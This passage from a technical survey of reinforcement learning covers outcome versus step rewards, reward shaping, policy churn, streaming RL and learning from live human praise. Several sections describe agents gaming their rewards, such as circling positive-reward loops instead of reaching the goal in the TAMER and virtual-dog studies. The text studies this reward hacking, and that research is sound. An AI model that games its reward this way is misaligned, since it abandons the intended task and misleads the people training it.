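Here *n* is the number of recorded episodes and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. Total rewards lie between 0 and 1. If episodes become twice as long, the learner needs eight times as many episodes to keep the error constant, provided *C* stays the same. This polynomial growth is much slower than the exponential growth under thumbs-up ratings.

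The constant *C* expresses the coverage condition. For every step, situation and action, it compares how often the policy π gets there with how often the recorded data do:

$$C=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{\text{probability of }(s,a)\text{ at step }h\text{ under }\pi}{\text{probability of }(s,a)\text{ at step }h\text{ in the data}}$$

If the data never include some action that π takes, *C* is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. In the ten-step example, the recorded chatbot picks each option half the time. A policy that always picks the first option does so twice as often as the chatbot at each step, so *C* is 2, as long as earlier choices do not change the later situations. Older analyses used the ratio between the probabilities of whole episodes. The recorded chatbot makes the same ten choices as the policy once in 1,024 episodes on average, so that ratio is 1,024, and it doubles with every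 further step.

Covering each step separately is enough, which is surprising because the fitted function could give step 1 too much reward and step 2 too little, so that the totals match but the individual rewards are wrong. The proof uses the fact that the future depends only on the current situation, not on how the episode reached it. If the errors before that point varied between episodes, the errors after it could not reliably cancel them, and some recorded totals would not match. The errors must therefore cancel along almost every route through well-covered situations, including new combinations of familiar steps.

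The theorem is less useful for a language model, because the situation at each word is the entire text so far. Two answers that differ in their first word therefore never share a situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then amounts to coverage of whole answers, which is the exponentially large ratio they wanted to avoid. Their guarantee also applies only to data collected in advance.

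The conversion also extends to comparisons, where a person says which of two episodes is better. The bound then includes a factor of e²ⱽ, where *V* is the largest possible total reward. The thumbs-up problem recurs here because a comparison is informative when two episodes are close in quality but reveals little about the size of a large difference.

### When final outcomes are not enough

Even when the conversion works, learning from a single total can take more episodes than learning from step rewards. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that learning from totals takes on the order of *H*⁴/ε² episodes when each step earns between 0 and 1 and coverage is good. The known lower bound with step rewards is *H*³/ε². For a ten-step episode, the extra factor of *H* means roughly ten times as many episodes. The paper's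 hard example is a fixed chain of steps with two actions at each, so neither exploration nor poor coverage can explain the extra episodes.

This seems to contradict the finding that extra segments hardly help when feedback is a sum. Different assumptions about noise probably explain the difference. Du and colleagues assume independent noise at each step, so the variance of a total grows in proportion to *H*. Ren and Xie allow any score between 0 and *H* that is right on average, and its variance can grow with *H*². A customer's rough grade for a whole support case is closer to the second kind of score.

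When an episode succeeds only if every step does, the number of episodes needed for learning can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need more than 2ᴴ⁻² recorded episodes to get within one eighth of the best success rate. That is 256 episodes for ten steps and about 268 million for thirty. The coverage constant is at most 2 in their example, but this does not reduce the number needed, because success is the product of the step rewards instead of their sum. The bound describes data from a policy that mostly guesses. A policy that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes 35 percent of ten-step episodes and 4 percent of thirty-step ones, so its data contain enough successes to learn from.

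*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own episodes. If a single set of data could in principle cover every policy well, learning from outcomes needs at most about *H* times as much data as a standard method with step rewards. The paper's algorithm adjusts its estimates of rewards and future success together. The paper also shows that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because the learner may reach a point where new episodes no longer correct the model's errors.

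They also construct a two-step task in which the coverage assumption does not help. The reward follows a simple formula with *d* unknown parameters. Known algorithms need about *d*²/ε² episodes when the reward is given at each step, but the number needed grows exponentially in *d* when only the total is given. So outcome rewards may not be enough even when episodes are short.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) examines how far back in an episode an outcome can reveal an error. It models an episode as a chain in which each later step can repair earlier mistakes or spoil good work. Each later step leaves at most a fixed fraction η of the evidence about an early step. For example, if each step has a 5 percent chance of turning a good state into a bad one or the reverse, η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)², or 0.81. After nine more steps, 15 percent of the evidence is left, so judging the first of ten steps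 takes about seven times as many outcomes as judging the last. Judging the first of 100 steps takes about a billion times as many.

With *n* outcomes, the farthest step that a learner can judge is approximately

$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps before the end, where Δ² measures how different the results of a good and a bad step are immediately afterward. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, this distance is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 but only 32 for η = 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps at η = 0.9.

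This limit matters less when the goal is only to raise the final score. If later steps usually cancel the effect of an early mistake, the mistake lowers the reward only slightly, and a policy can earn nearly the maximum without ever correcting it. The limit matters more when each step has to be valid in its own right, as in a written proof. Emadi argues that the equivalence Jia and colleagues proved does not apply in this setting, because the coverage constant grows exponentially with episode length.

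Pooling more attempts from the same starting point has limited benefit when their outcomes are correlated. Emadi shows that if the correlation is ρ, any number of attempts is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, 64 attempts are worth about nine independent ones by the standard formula.

Intermediate checks work better because each one restarts the decay of evidence. When evidence decays at the same rate at every step, evenly spaced checks are best for the step that is hardest to judge. But summing their results can reward the wrong behavior. If errors are independent, a policy that gets each step right 99 percent of the time averages 99 out of 100 but completes a 100-step episode without error only 37 percent of the time.

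Other results find a milder gap. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) shows that learning to check a chain of *n* steps takes more examples with outcome labels than with step labels, by a factor that grows as *n*/ln *n*. For 20 steps this is 6.7, which matches the measured ratio, though the exact match is partly luck because the theorem fixes the ratio only up to a constant. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* explains how a model can learn about steps without any step labels. If the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome, a model can't predict outcomes accurately without learning about the steps. The guarantee weakens if the steps determine the outcome only loosely, or if training doesn't make the predictions accurate.

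### Rewards that arrive late or mixed together

Delaying rewards causes a different kind of loss from summing them. In *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out that work on delay usually lets each reward arrive separately, so the learner still knows which step earned it. They study the case where the learner sees only the sum of the rewards at the end of each episode. For problems whose rewards and transitions follow linear formulas, they prove that regret still grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Summing the rewards raises regret by a polynomial factor in episode length but does not change this growth rate.

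*Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2023) compares learners that update as soon as any delayed feedback arrives with learners that wait until enough has accumulated. Under both rules, delay adds a term to the regret that is proportional to the average delay and hardly grows with the number of episodes, so it becomes negligible over a long run. The bounds therefore give little reason to prefer either rule. Waiting changes the policy less often, but regret does not measure this.

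Delay is more harmful when the rewards keep changing. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) allows the cost of each action to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. If the learner eventually finds out what every action would have cost, regret grows with √(*K* + *D*), where *K* is the number of episodes and *D* is the sum of all the delays. If feedback always arrives eight episodes late, *D* is 8*K* and this term is three times as large as it would be without delay, however long training lasts.

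Late rewards can also arrive mixed together. An advertiser may see the day's total sales without knowing which earlier advertisement led to each one. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses among *N* options and sees only the sum of whatever rewards happen to arrive in each round. If delays have a known upper limit that is not too large, its regret over *T* rounds is at most on the order of

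$$\sqrt{NT\log N}+N\times(\text{average delay})$$

With ten options, a million rounds and an average delay of 50 rounds, the first term is about 4,800 and the second is 500, ignoring constant factors. So losing track of which choice earned which reward adds little to the loss caused by delay.

The algorithm achieves this by switching rarely. It uses each option for a long stretch, so that most of the rewards arriving during that time belong to that option. After each round of comparisons, it drops the options that are clearly worse and discards the feedback from a transition period. It must know the average delay in advance. A developer whose ratings arrive late and without version labels could do something similar by keeping each chatbot version in use for much longer than the typical delay. Switching rarely is meant to attribute rewards correctly, but it also keeps behavior steady between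 switches.

### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A developer who adds step rewards to speed up learning can accidentally change what the policy learns to do. Suppose the chatbot earns 2 points for finishing a diagnosis and 3 points for then running a line test. If it can reopen the diagnosis without losing points, it earns 5 points each time it repeats the two steps. When repeating them earns more than solving the case, the best policy under the new rewards is to keep repeating them and leave the case unsolved.

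Potential-based shaping prevents this. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999. The developer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds the following reward for a step from *s* to *s*′:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now, and it equals 1 if timing does not matter. Let the potential be 0 when the case opens, 2 after the diagnosis and 5 after the line test. With γ = 1, the chatbot earns +2 for the diagnosis, +3 for the test and −5 for starting again, so a full loop totals zero. With γ = 0.9, the three rewards are 1.8, 2.5 and −5. Discounting the second by 0.9 and the third by 0.81 gives a total of 1.8 + 2.25 − 4.05 = 0.

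The same cancellation works for any episode. With γ = 1, the potential of each intermediate situation is added once and subtracted once, so the added rewards sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every ending has a potential of zero, this sum is the same for every policy and can't change which policy is best. This holds even if the potentials are poor guesses, although poor guesses can slow learning. If endings have different potentials, however, the best policy can change. For example, if "case closed without a fix" had a potential of 5 and "case passed to a technician" had 0, the chatbot would earn 5 more points for closing the case than for passing it on.

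Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added step reward without this form changes the best policy in some task. For example, if the added rewards around a loop sum to more than zero, circling becomes the better choice in a task with a small enough reward for finishing.

Shaping has no effect on a method that compares only whole episodes. When all the answers to a question start from the same situation, shaping adds the same amount to each total, and subtracting the group average removes that amount. Shaping can help only if the algorithm gives different steps different credit.

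One natural potential is the chance of eventual success. Suppose that chance rises from 50 to 80 to 90 percent as the chatbot works, and the case then succeeds. Rewarding each change gives 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. A case that goes from 50 to 80 percent and then fails earns 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The totals differ by 1, as do the original scores for success and failure. When each action has a predictable result, these changes are the advantages of the policy used to estimate the chances. Jia and colleagues prove more generally that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged.

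Rewarding the chances themselves is unsafe. The rewards in the successful case would total 0.8 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.7, and a chatbot could increase its total by reaching a promising position early and being rewarded for it at every later step. Jia and colleagues construct a task where the best policy under such rewards falls short of the true best by at least a third of the maximum total. In practice, a developer must estimate the advantages, for example with a trained process reward model, and the theorem's allowance for estimation error grows with episode length.

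Later processing can also undo the guarantee. The step-scored version of GRPO subtracts the group's average step score from every step, which shifts an answer's total in proportion to its number of steps. Suppose two answers both raise the chance of success from 50 to 100 percent, one in two steps and the other in five. Each has a total of 0.5, and the average over their seven steps is 0.143. The subtraction then leaves the short answer with a total of +0.21 and the long one with −0.21, so training would favor the short answer even though both solved the problem.

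## Experiments with game-playing and robot agents

Regret bounds don't show how much a policy changes from one update to the next. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured this in agents learning to play Atari games and found far more change than experts expected.

The agents use variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes the screen as input and estimates the future score for each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action, so its policy changes whenever a different action's estimate becomes the highest.

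In a situation *s*, the change from policy π to policy π′ is

$$W(\pi,\pi'\mid s)=\tfrac12\sum_a\left|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\right|$$

*W* is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. If an agent goes from choosing left 70 percent of the time to choosing it 50 percent of the time, *W* is 0.2. A greedy policy puts all its probability on one action, so *W* is 1 if the preferred action changes and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging *W* over many situations gives the policy churn.

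In a typical run, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10 percent of situations. DQN makes about 10 million updates, so the preferred action in an average situation changes about a million times. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10 percent of situations, the median guess was 1,000.

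Churn also continued after the score had leveled off. In Pong, each update late in training still changed about 5 percent of preferred actions, even though the score was near its maximum. This jitter can be harmless. For example, the paddle's direction hardly matters while the ball is moving away.

One agent pooled 32 steps of play in each update and had a churn of about 9 percent, while another pooled 2,560 and had about 6 percent. Churn can therefore persist with large batches, but the agents also differed in network, optimizer and much else, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling.

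### What causes churn, and whether to reduce it

Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes of churn by removing them one at a time. Churn stayed high when they trained on data from a fixed policy, so changing data were not the main cause. It also stayed high when they trained the network on actual total scores instead of targets based partly on its own estimates. Interchangeable actions did not explain it either, because most switches were between actions with different effects.

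Two other changes did reduce churn. A training rule that widens the gap between the best and second-best estimates made it harder for one action to overtake another. Switching from a deep network to a linear function reduced churn greatly. Schaul and colleagues concluded that churn probably requires both noisy updates and a network in which every update can affect its output in every situation.

However, churn can help an agent explore. A greedy agent in a nearly deterministic game would keep repeating itself, so DQN normally takes occasional random actions. When Schaul and colleagues turned these off, the agents still learned well in many games because their preferred actions kept changing. When the agents instead acted on a copy of the network refreshed only every 120,000 frames, performance sometimes fell even with random actions. With the delayed copy and no random actions, performance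 collapsed in most games. Refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit, so exploration needs much less churn than DQN produces.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) describes how churn can also compound in agents with separate networks for estimating future reward and for choosing actions. An update on one batch shifts the value estimates for situations outside it. The shifted estimates push the policy in a slightly wrong direction, and the changed policy then distorts the next value estimates. PPO's clipping does not prevent this because it applies only to situations in the current batch, so the policy can move past the clipping margin in all others.

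Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, draws a second random batch at each update and penalizes changes in the network's outputs on that batch. They tested it with PPO on simulated robots, using networks four times wider than usual. The average final score rose from 3,014 to 4,917 for a four-legged robot called Ant and from 2,998 to 4,831 for a humanoid, over six seeds each. CHAIN reduces churn but still lets the policy change, so this is consistent with the exploration result.

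In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) say that few methods aim for steadier learning, and propose one that makes separately trained agents behave alike. It makes an agent act more randomly wherever two value estimates disagree. In 18 control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by up to a factor of 100 and the variance of their scores by about half. Both figures measure the spread between seeds, so a method could do well on them while its agents still change a great deal from one update to the next.

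### Learning from one step at a time

DQN stores up to a million transitions and trains on random samples of them. A transition records one step of experience as a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. As *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) explains, this replay lets the agent reuse each transition and steadies its updates by averaging over many. A streaming agent instead updates from each transition as it arrives and then discards it. It therefore updates sooner than an agent that waits for the end of each episode, which can last thousands of steps.

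In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024, since revised and expanded), Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues tested standard agents that had to learn this way. They cut the buffer to one transition for DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which normally stores up to a million transitions. DQN played 58 Atari games, while PPO and SAC learned 50 simulated control tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole.

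Elsayed and colleagues tried 30 combinations of settings for each method, chose the best one for each task and ran it 30 times. The median scores were still close to those of a random policy. Two older algorithms designed for streaming also did badly with deep networks, and one diverged on 35 of the 50 control tasks even with its best settings. The researchers call this failure the stream barrier.

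Elsayed and colleagues also tested the standard methods with buffers of different sizes, from one transition to a million for DQN and SAC, and from one to 100,000 for PPO. Median scores were poor with small and moderate buffers and recovered with large ones, although they did not improve with every increase in size.

The experiment shows that these methods depend on stored experience, but not which of its effects they need. A one-transition buffer removes averaging and reuse, and also makes successive updates come from nearly identical moments of play, so the experiment can't measure the benefit of pooling alone.

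### How Stream-X keeps each update small

Elsayed and colleagues' remedy, Stream-X, adds three components to a streaming algorithm. The algorithm needs a learning signal at every step, even when the final result is still far off. It gets one from a value function *V*, which predicts future reward, by computing the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 50 points for a walking robot. The robot takes a step, earns 1 point, and the prediction rises to 52. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, δ is 1 + 0.99 × 52 − 50 = 2.48, so the step went better than predicted.

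Earlier steps may deserve some of the credit, so most versions of Stream-X keep an eligibility trace, a running sum of past gradients in which older ones fade. With Stream-X's settings, each gradient keeps 79.2 percent of its weight per step, so an action from ten steps ago gets about a tenth of the weight of the latest one. The suggested change to the parameters, *u*, is δ times the trace. The trace spreads credit over past steps but does not average out the noise in δ as a batch would.

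The first component of Stream-X normalizes inputs and rewards. The agent keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each input and uses them to put all inputs on a common scale. It also divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running reward total. Without this step, a game that awards thousands of points would cause much larger updates than one that awards single points.

The second component stabilizes the network's internal signals. Layer normalization rescales the values within each layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network also starts with about 95 percent of its connection weights at zero, which limits how much early learning in one situation interferes with others.

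The third component limits each parameter's change. For every parameter *i*, the agent tracks the largest recent suggestion and divides the current one by it:

$$v_{t,i}=\max(\beta v_{t-1,i},\,|u_{t,i}|),\qquad \Delta_{t,i}=\alpha\,\frac{u_{t,i}}{v_{t,i}+\epsilon}$$

Here α is the step size, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and β sets how slowly the maximum fades. The value of *v* is always at least as large as the current suggestion, so the fraction is less than 1 in size and no parameter can move by more than α in one update, however extreme the feedback.

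Suppose the suggested changes to one parameter are usually about 0.1, and then one of 10 arrives. Plain gradient descent would move the parameter 100 times as far as usual. Stream-X would move it by at most α. RMSProp, a common optimizer that divides by a running average, could move it by up to about 32α at a typical setting, because the average takes time to adjust.

However, this protection means that one extreme result can slow learning for a long time, though only for the parameters it affects. The spike raises the maximum to 10, so the next ordinary suggestion moves the parameter by only 0.01α. With β = 0.99995, the maximum takes about 13,900 steps to halve and about 92,000 to return to 0.1.

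### Results against batch methods

The table gives median scores for two of the Stream-X algorithms, on a scale where 0 is random play or worse and 1 is the best average result of any method compared on that task.

| Tasks | Method | Stored transitions | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 Atari games | DQN | 1 | Below 0.001 |
| | Ordinary streaming Q-learning | None | 0.148 |
| | DQN | 1,000,000 | 0.662 |
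| | Stream-SARSA | None | 0.975 |
| 50 control tasks | SAC | 1 | 0.044 |
| | PPO | 1 | 0.072 |
| | Stream-RAC | None | 0.519 |
| | Better of PPO and SAC on each task | 2,048 or 1,000,000 | 1.000 |

On Atari, streaming did better than batch learning with DQN, an old benchmark from the early 2010s. On the control tasks, Stream-X learned far more than the other streaming methods but fell well short of the better batch method. That comparison favors batch learning because it takes the better of two batch methods on every task. Stream-X also used one fixed configuration per algorithm in each set of tasks, while the failing streaming methods used the best of 30 configurations for each task.

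Bounding the updates was essential on some tasks but not enough on its own. When Elsayed and colleagues removed the bound, learning on Ant became severely unstable and performance collapsed. On the humanoid, layer normalization and input scaling were critical. In the Atari game Enduro, removing almost any component except the bound made little difference to the final score.

### Setting the size of the behavioral change

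Stream-X limits how far each parameter moves, but the same movement can have almost no effect on behavior in one situation and a large effect in another. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, choose the desired change in the output first and then calculate the step size that should produce it. For a value prediction, the aim is to remove a fixed fraction η of the current error. In the simplest case, the step size is

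$$\alpha_t=\frac{\eta}{\lVert\nabla V(s_t)\rVert^2}$$

The denominator measures how sensitive the prediction is to the parameters, and the step shrinks when that sensitivity is high. This sets the gain from the funnel calculation directly, so a change in sensitivity no longer makes a safe learning rate unstable.

For the policy, the method sets the change in the log-probability of the action just taken:

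$$\log\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\approx\eta\,\frac{A}{\bar A}$$

*A* is the action's advantage and *Ā* is a running average of the size of recent advantages. With η = 0.01, an advantage of typical size raises a probability of 40 percent to about 40.4 percent. An advantage ten times as large raises it to about 44.2 percent, so the rule sets the size of a typical change but does not strictly limit larger ones.

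The formulas rely on a linear approximation, so Sharifnassab and colleagues checked the actual changes on three robot tasks with traces turned off. For nearly all updates, the change in log-probability was between 94 and 103 percent of the intended one. The full method scored 5,513 on Ant and 6,227 on the humanoid, while the 2024 version of Stream-X scored 4,898 and 4,920.

The new method also depended less on reward scaling. Without it, the new method still scored 5,423 on Ant, while the older one fell to 558. But removing layer normalization cut the new method's score to 2,323, so controlling the step does not replace all the other safeguards.

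Sharifnassab and colleagues also point out a remaining source of churn. When a prediction is insensitive to the parameters, the rule takes a large step, which may cause large unintended changes in other situations. They tried a more conservative step size to prevent this, but it did not help in their tests.

### Adapting when conditions change

Averaging over old experience is riskier when that experience no longer applies. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by having Ant walk on a floor whose friction switched between high and very low every 2 million steps, without signaling the change to the agent. They ran each method 60 times for 20 million steps each, so Ant walked on each floor five times per run.

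The streaming agent recovered after every switch. Toward the end of each period, its average score matched or exceeded its score on the previous visit to the same floor. Between the first and fifth visits, the score rose by about 850 on the high-friction floor and by about 1,000 on the slippery one. SAC learned the first floor well but collapsed after the first switch and never recovered. PPO did not collapse like SAC, but it did not recover and improve as the streaming agent did.

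Stale data can explain only part of SAC's failure. Its buffer held a million transitions, so by halfway through each period it contained only data from the current floor. Performance still stayed low. Smaller buffers helped in some periods, but none matched the streaming agent. Elsayed and colleagues do not establish how much of the advantage came from immediate updates and how much from the other parts of Stream-X.

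In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) tested agents that already had a working policy. They pretrained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO to walk to a goal. The robot then learned from one step at a time for 500,000 steps under familiar conditions. After that, one of its legs jammed, the floor became slippery or the goals moved to one side, and the robot had 1.5 million more steps to adapt.

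Most streaming variants used the update limits from the 2024 version of Stream-X. Overshooting-bounded gradient descent (ObGD) shrinks the whole update when the error and the eligibility trace are large. AdaptiveObGD also rescales each parameter's update by its recent size. The table shows the highest success rate during adaptation, with the average over the whole period in parentheses.

| Learning after the change | Jammed leg | Moved goals | Slippery floor |
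|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch PPO | 41% (11%) | 6% (1%) | 0.4% (0%) |
| Streaming with Adam | 19% (8%) | 11% (3%) | 3% (0.3%) |
| Streaming with ObGD | 94% (64%) | 81% (31%) | 42% (11%) |
| Streaming with AdaptiveObGD | 97% (75%) | 66% (18%) | 37% (10%) |
| AdaptiveObGD with layer normalization | 86% (54%) | 85% (44%) | 68% (28%) |

The averages are more reliable than the maximums, since each maximum is the best of about 150 tests and so benefits from luck. The slippery-floor result is hard to interpret because the reported friction coefficient is −1.8, which no real floor can have.

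Streaming with Adam did about as badly as batch PPO, so immediate updating alone did not produce the large gains. The bounded methods did much better, but they also used eligibility traces, which the Adam version lacked, so the bound may not explain all of the improvement. Vitchutripop and colleagues did not test batch PPO with a bounded optimizer, so the update rule could have mattered more than the schedule.

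They also measured jitter as the average difference in success rate between successive tests, run every 10,000 steps. With the jammed leg, the difference was 12.4 percentage points for ObGD and 6.7 for AdaptiveObGD. Each test had only 50 episodes, so at their average success rates, chance alone would produce differences of about 8 points for ObGD and 7 for AdaptiveObGD. AdaptiveObGD's jitter may therefore be mostly noise, while ObGD's is probably real. Adam had the lowest figure, 3.9 points, but only because the robot nearly always failed.

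The gains were less durable when robots had to handle objects. A robot arm pushing a cube to a new place succeeded 78 percent of the time with the best method, but all the methods later declined to around 20 percent. A humanoid with impaired joints improved its success rate at moving a box from 8 percent to at most 25 percent. Even before the change in conditions, the pretrained policies for these tasks diverged rapidly under the locomotion settings, and Vitchutripop and colleagues had to retune the settings extensively. A bound that keeps one policy stable can therefore be too loose for another.

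### What does not carry over to language models

Single-step updates work in these agents, but this does not mean that a chatbot could learn from one word at a time. In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025), as in much language-model training, the reward is zero for every word until the last. A streaming agent can learn before an episode ends because its value function predicts the result, but GRPO has no value function and must compare several complete answers.

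Language-model training therefore works with much larger units. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats a complete response as one action. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a system for training language-model agents, collects 128 completed episodes for each update. Even with its smallest schedule change, each update would still use far more data than the single transition used in the streaming experiments.

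Elsayed and colleagues' agents begin with random networks and have no skills to lose, whereas a language model begins with broad abilities that a bad update could damage. The pretrained robots are a closer comparison, but each knew only one task.

The 10 percent churn figure does not transfer to language models either, because it counts changes in the top-ranked action of agents that almost always take that action. A language model usually samples its words, so when two words are nearly tied, a swap in their order hardly affects what it writes. Schaul and colleagues expected less churn in methods that adjust probabilities directly, although one preliminary result suggested the opposite. Sampling also varies a language model's answers, so the model probably depends less on churn for exploration.

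The Atari agents trained on the game's own score, which was also the measure of success. None of these experiments tested whether bounded updates prevent reward hacking when the training reward differs from the measure of success. Limiting the size of each update can slow a policy from learning to exploit a flawed reward, but the policy can still learn to do so through thousands of small updates in the same direction.

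## Experiments with people who reward an agent step by step

In the Atari and robot experiments, a program calculated the rewards, so the same event always earned the same score. People are less consistent. Someone who praises or scolds an agent after every move gives dense feedback, but the meaning of each score depends on what the person is trying to tell the agent. Most of the evidence on this is old and comes from small tasks, some with only nine positions.

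In 2009, Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, a method for training an agent with live human feedback. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for reward (+1) or another for punishment (−1), repeatedly for emphasis. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) explains that TAMER first works out which recent actions each key press probably refers to. It then fits a model that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for any action in any situation. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward and ignores everything that might happen afterward, which corresponds to a discount factor γ of 0.

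*Deep TAMER* (2017) tested step-by-step human rewards with a deep neural network on the game Bowling. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, and every agent then scored at least as well as its trainer had.

### Praise that rewards going in circles

Agents with programmed rewards rarely use a discount factor below 0.9, so ignoring future reward is unusual. Knox and Stone argue that agents trained by human feedback must ignore it in tasks that end at a goal, because people give more praise than criticism. In two of their earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of these trainers were training Tetris agents that could not clear even ten lines per game.

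A small grid shows why this is a problem. It has four cells in a square, with the goal just to the right of the top right cell. The agent starts at the bottom left. The trainer gives +1 when it moves right, +1 when it moves up and +5 when it then enters the goal. If the agent turns left instead of entering the goal, the trainer gives −1, then gives no reward as the agent moves back down to the start. The full loop earns a total of +1, and the agent can repeat it forever.

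At the top right cell, entering the goal earns 5 and ends the episode. Without discounting, circling forever earns an unlimited amount. With γ = 0.99, circling is worth about 24, so the agent still prefers it. With γ = 0.9, circling is worth only about 1.6, so the agent enters the goal. The agent's preference changes at a γ of about 0.96. With γ = 0, the agent compares only the immediate rewards, +5 and −1.

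Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. They tested it on mountain car, a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They took reward models fitted to 19 people's TAMER sessions and had a second algorithm learn from each model for 4,000 episodes at various discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible final performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. Yet for every model, the predicted human reward per episode was higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, which makes this a case of reward hacking. With γ = 1, agents often performed well for a while before their performance fell quickly to the minimum.

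The 19 people had trained an agent that ignored future rewards, and they might have rewarded an agent that considered them differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment with live training. Their 42 online participants used the two keys to guide a simulated robot through a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Each participant trained an agent with one of five discount factors. Success again fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 fitted reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

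Trainers adapted to some extent. Most of those with a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward. But half of all the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive loop.

### What heavy discounting gives up

An agent that considers only the next reward learns which moves the trainer likes, but not what the moves are for. The trainer has to teach every move, and the agent can't find a better route than the one it was taught.

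Knox and Stone found an alternative that kept the agent far-sighted. They sent it back to the start whenever it reached the goal and let it treat the whole session as one continuous task, so reaching the goal no longer cut off future praise. In the four-cell example, the agent would earn 7 points every three moves by going to the goal but only 1 point every four moves by circling.

Knox and Stone tested this version with 107 people. Performance was similar at every discount factor (γ) below 1, but agents with higher discount factors learned more about the goal itself. After training, Knox and Stone blocked the usual route and checked whether the successfully trained agents could find another. Of these agents, 9 of 19 did with γ = 0.99, 1 of 14 did with γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values.

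However, this remedy depends on thorough planning. The agent recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mostly updated cells near the agent, performance fell sharply. Praise made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones, which started with a value of zero, so the agent stayed where it was.

The same experiment gives some evidence about whether corrections last. When the task ended at the goal, 7 of the 9 agents that used local updates and completed the shortest route early in training later relapsed into a worse route. In the continuous version, 4 of 11 such agents did. With so few agents, chance could explain the difference.

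### Praise as a message

Why do people create these loops? A trainer could intend a reward either as an incentive for the agent to collect or as a message that the last action was correct. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a task designed to distinguish the two. On a grid of nine tiles, a virtual dog has to walk along a path to a house without stepping into a garden. The correct route takes four moves. Participants rate moves on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding and praise in between.

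In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 single moves by different dogs, covering every possible move on the grid. The ratings of 36 people contained at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog would exploit. One six-move loop, up the path and back through the garden, earned +1.20 on average. People seemed to understand that a dog would like such a loop, since 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback.

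Participants followed two main strategies. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 judged the tile that the dog stepped onto, so they praised it for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. These ratings reward the dog for walking back and forth on the path.

Trainers reduce their praise once the dog has learned, but slowly. Ho and colleagues tested this with a dog programmed to improve regardless of the feedback it got. After two in-game days of perfect performance, 37 people still gave the six-move loop an average total of +0.67. A separate group of 41 people saw seven perfect days, and their average total of +0.19 was not clearly different from zero.

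The strongest evidence comes from three experiments in which the learner responded to the feedback. Each had 180 participants, who trained a virtual dog or child for ten game days by choosing one of five responses after each move. Some learners tried to maximize total reward, while others treated each response as evidence about which behavior the trainer wanted. Participants could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but they were far more successful at teaching the whole task to learners that treated feedback as evidence. The reward-maximizing learners tended to collect praise on the path without entering the house.

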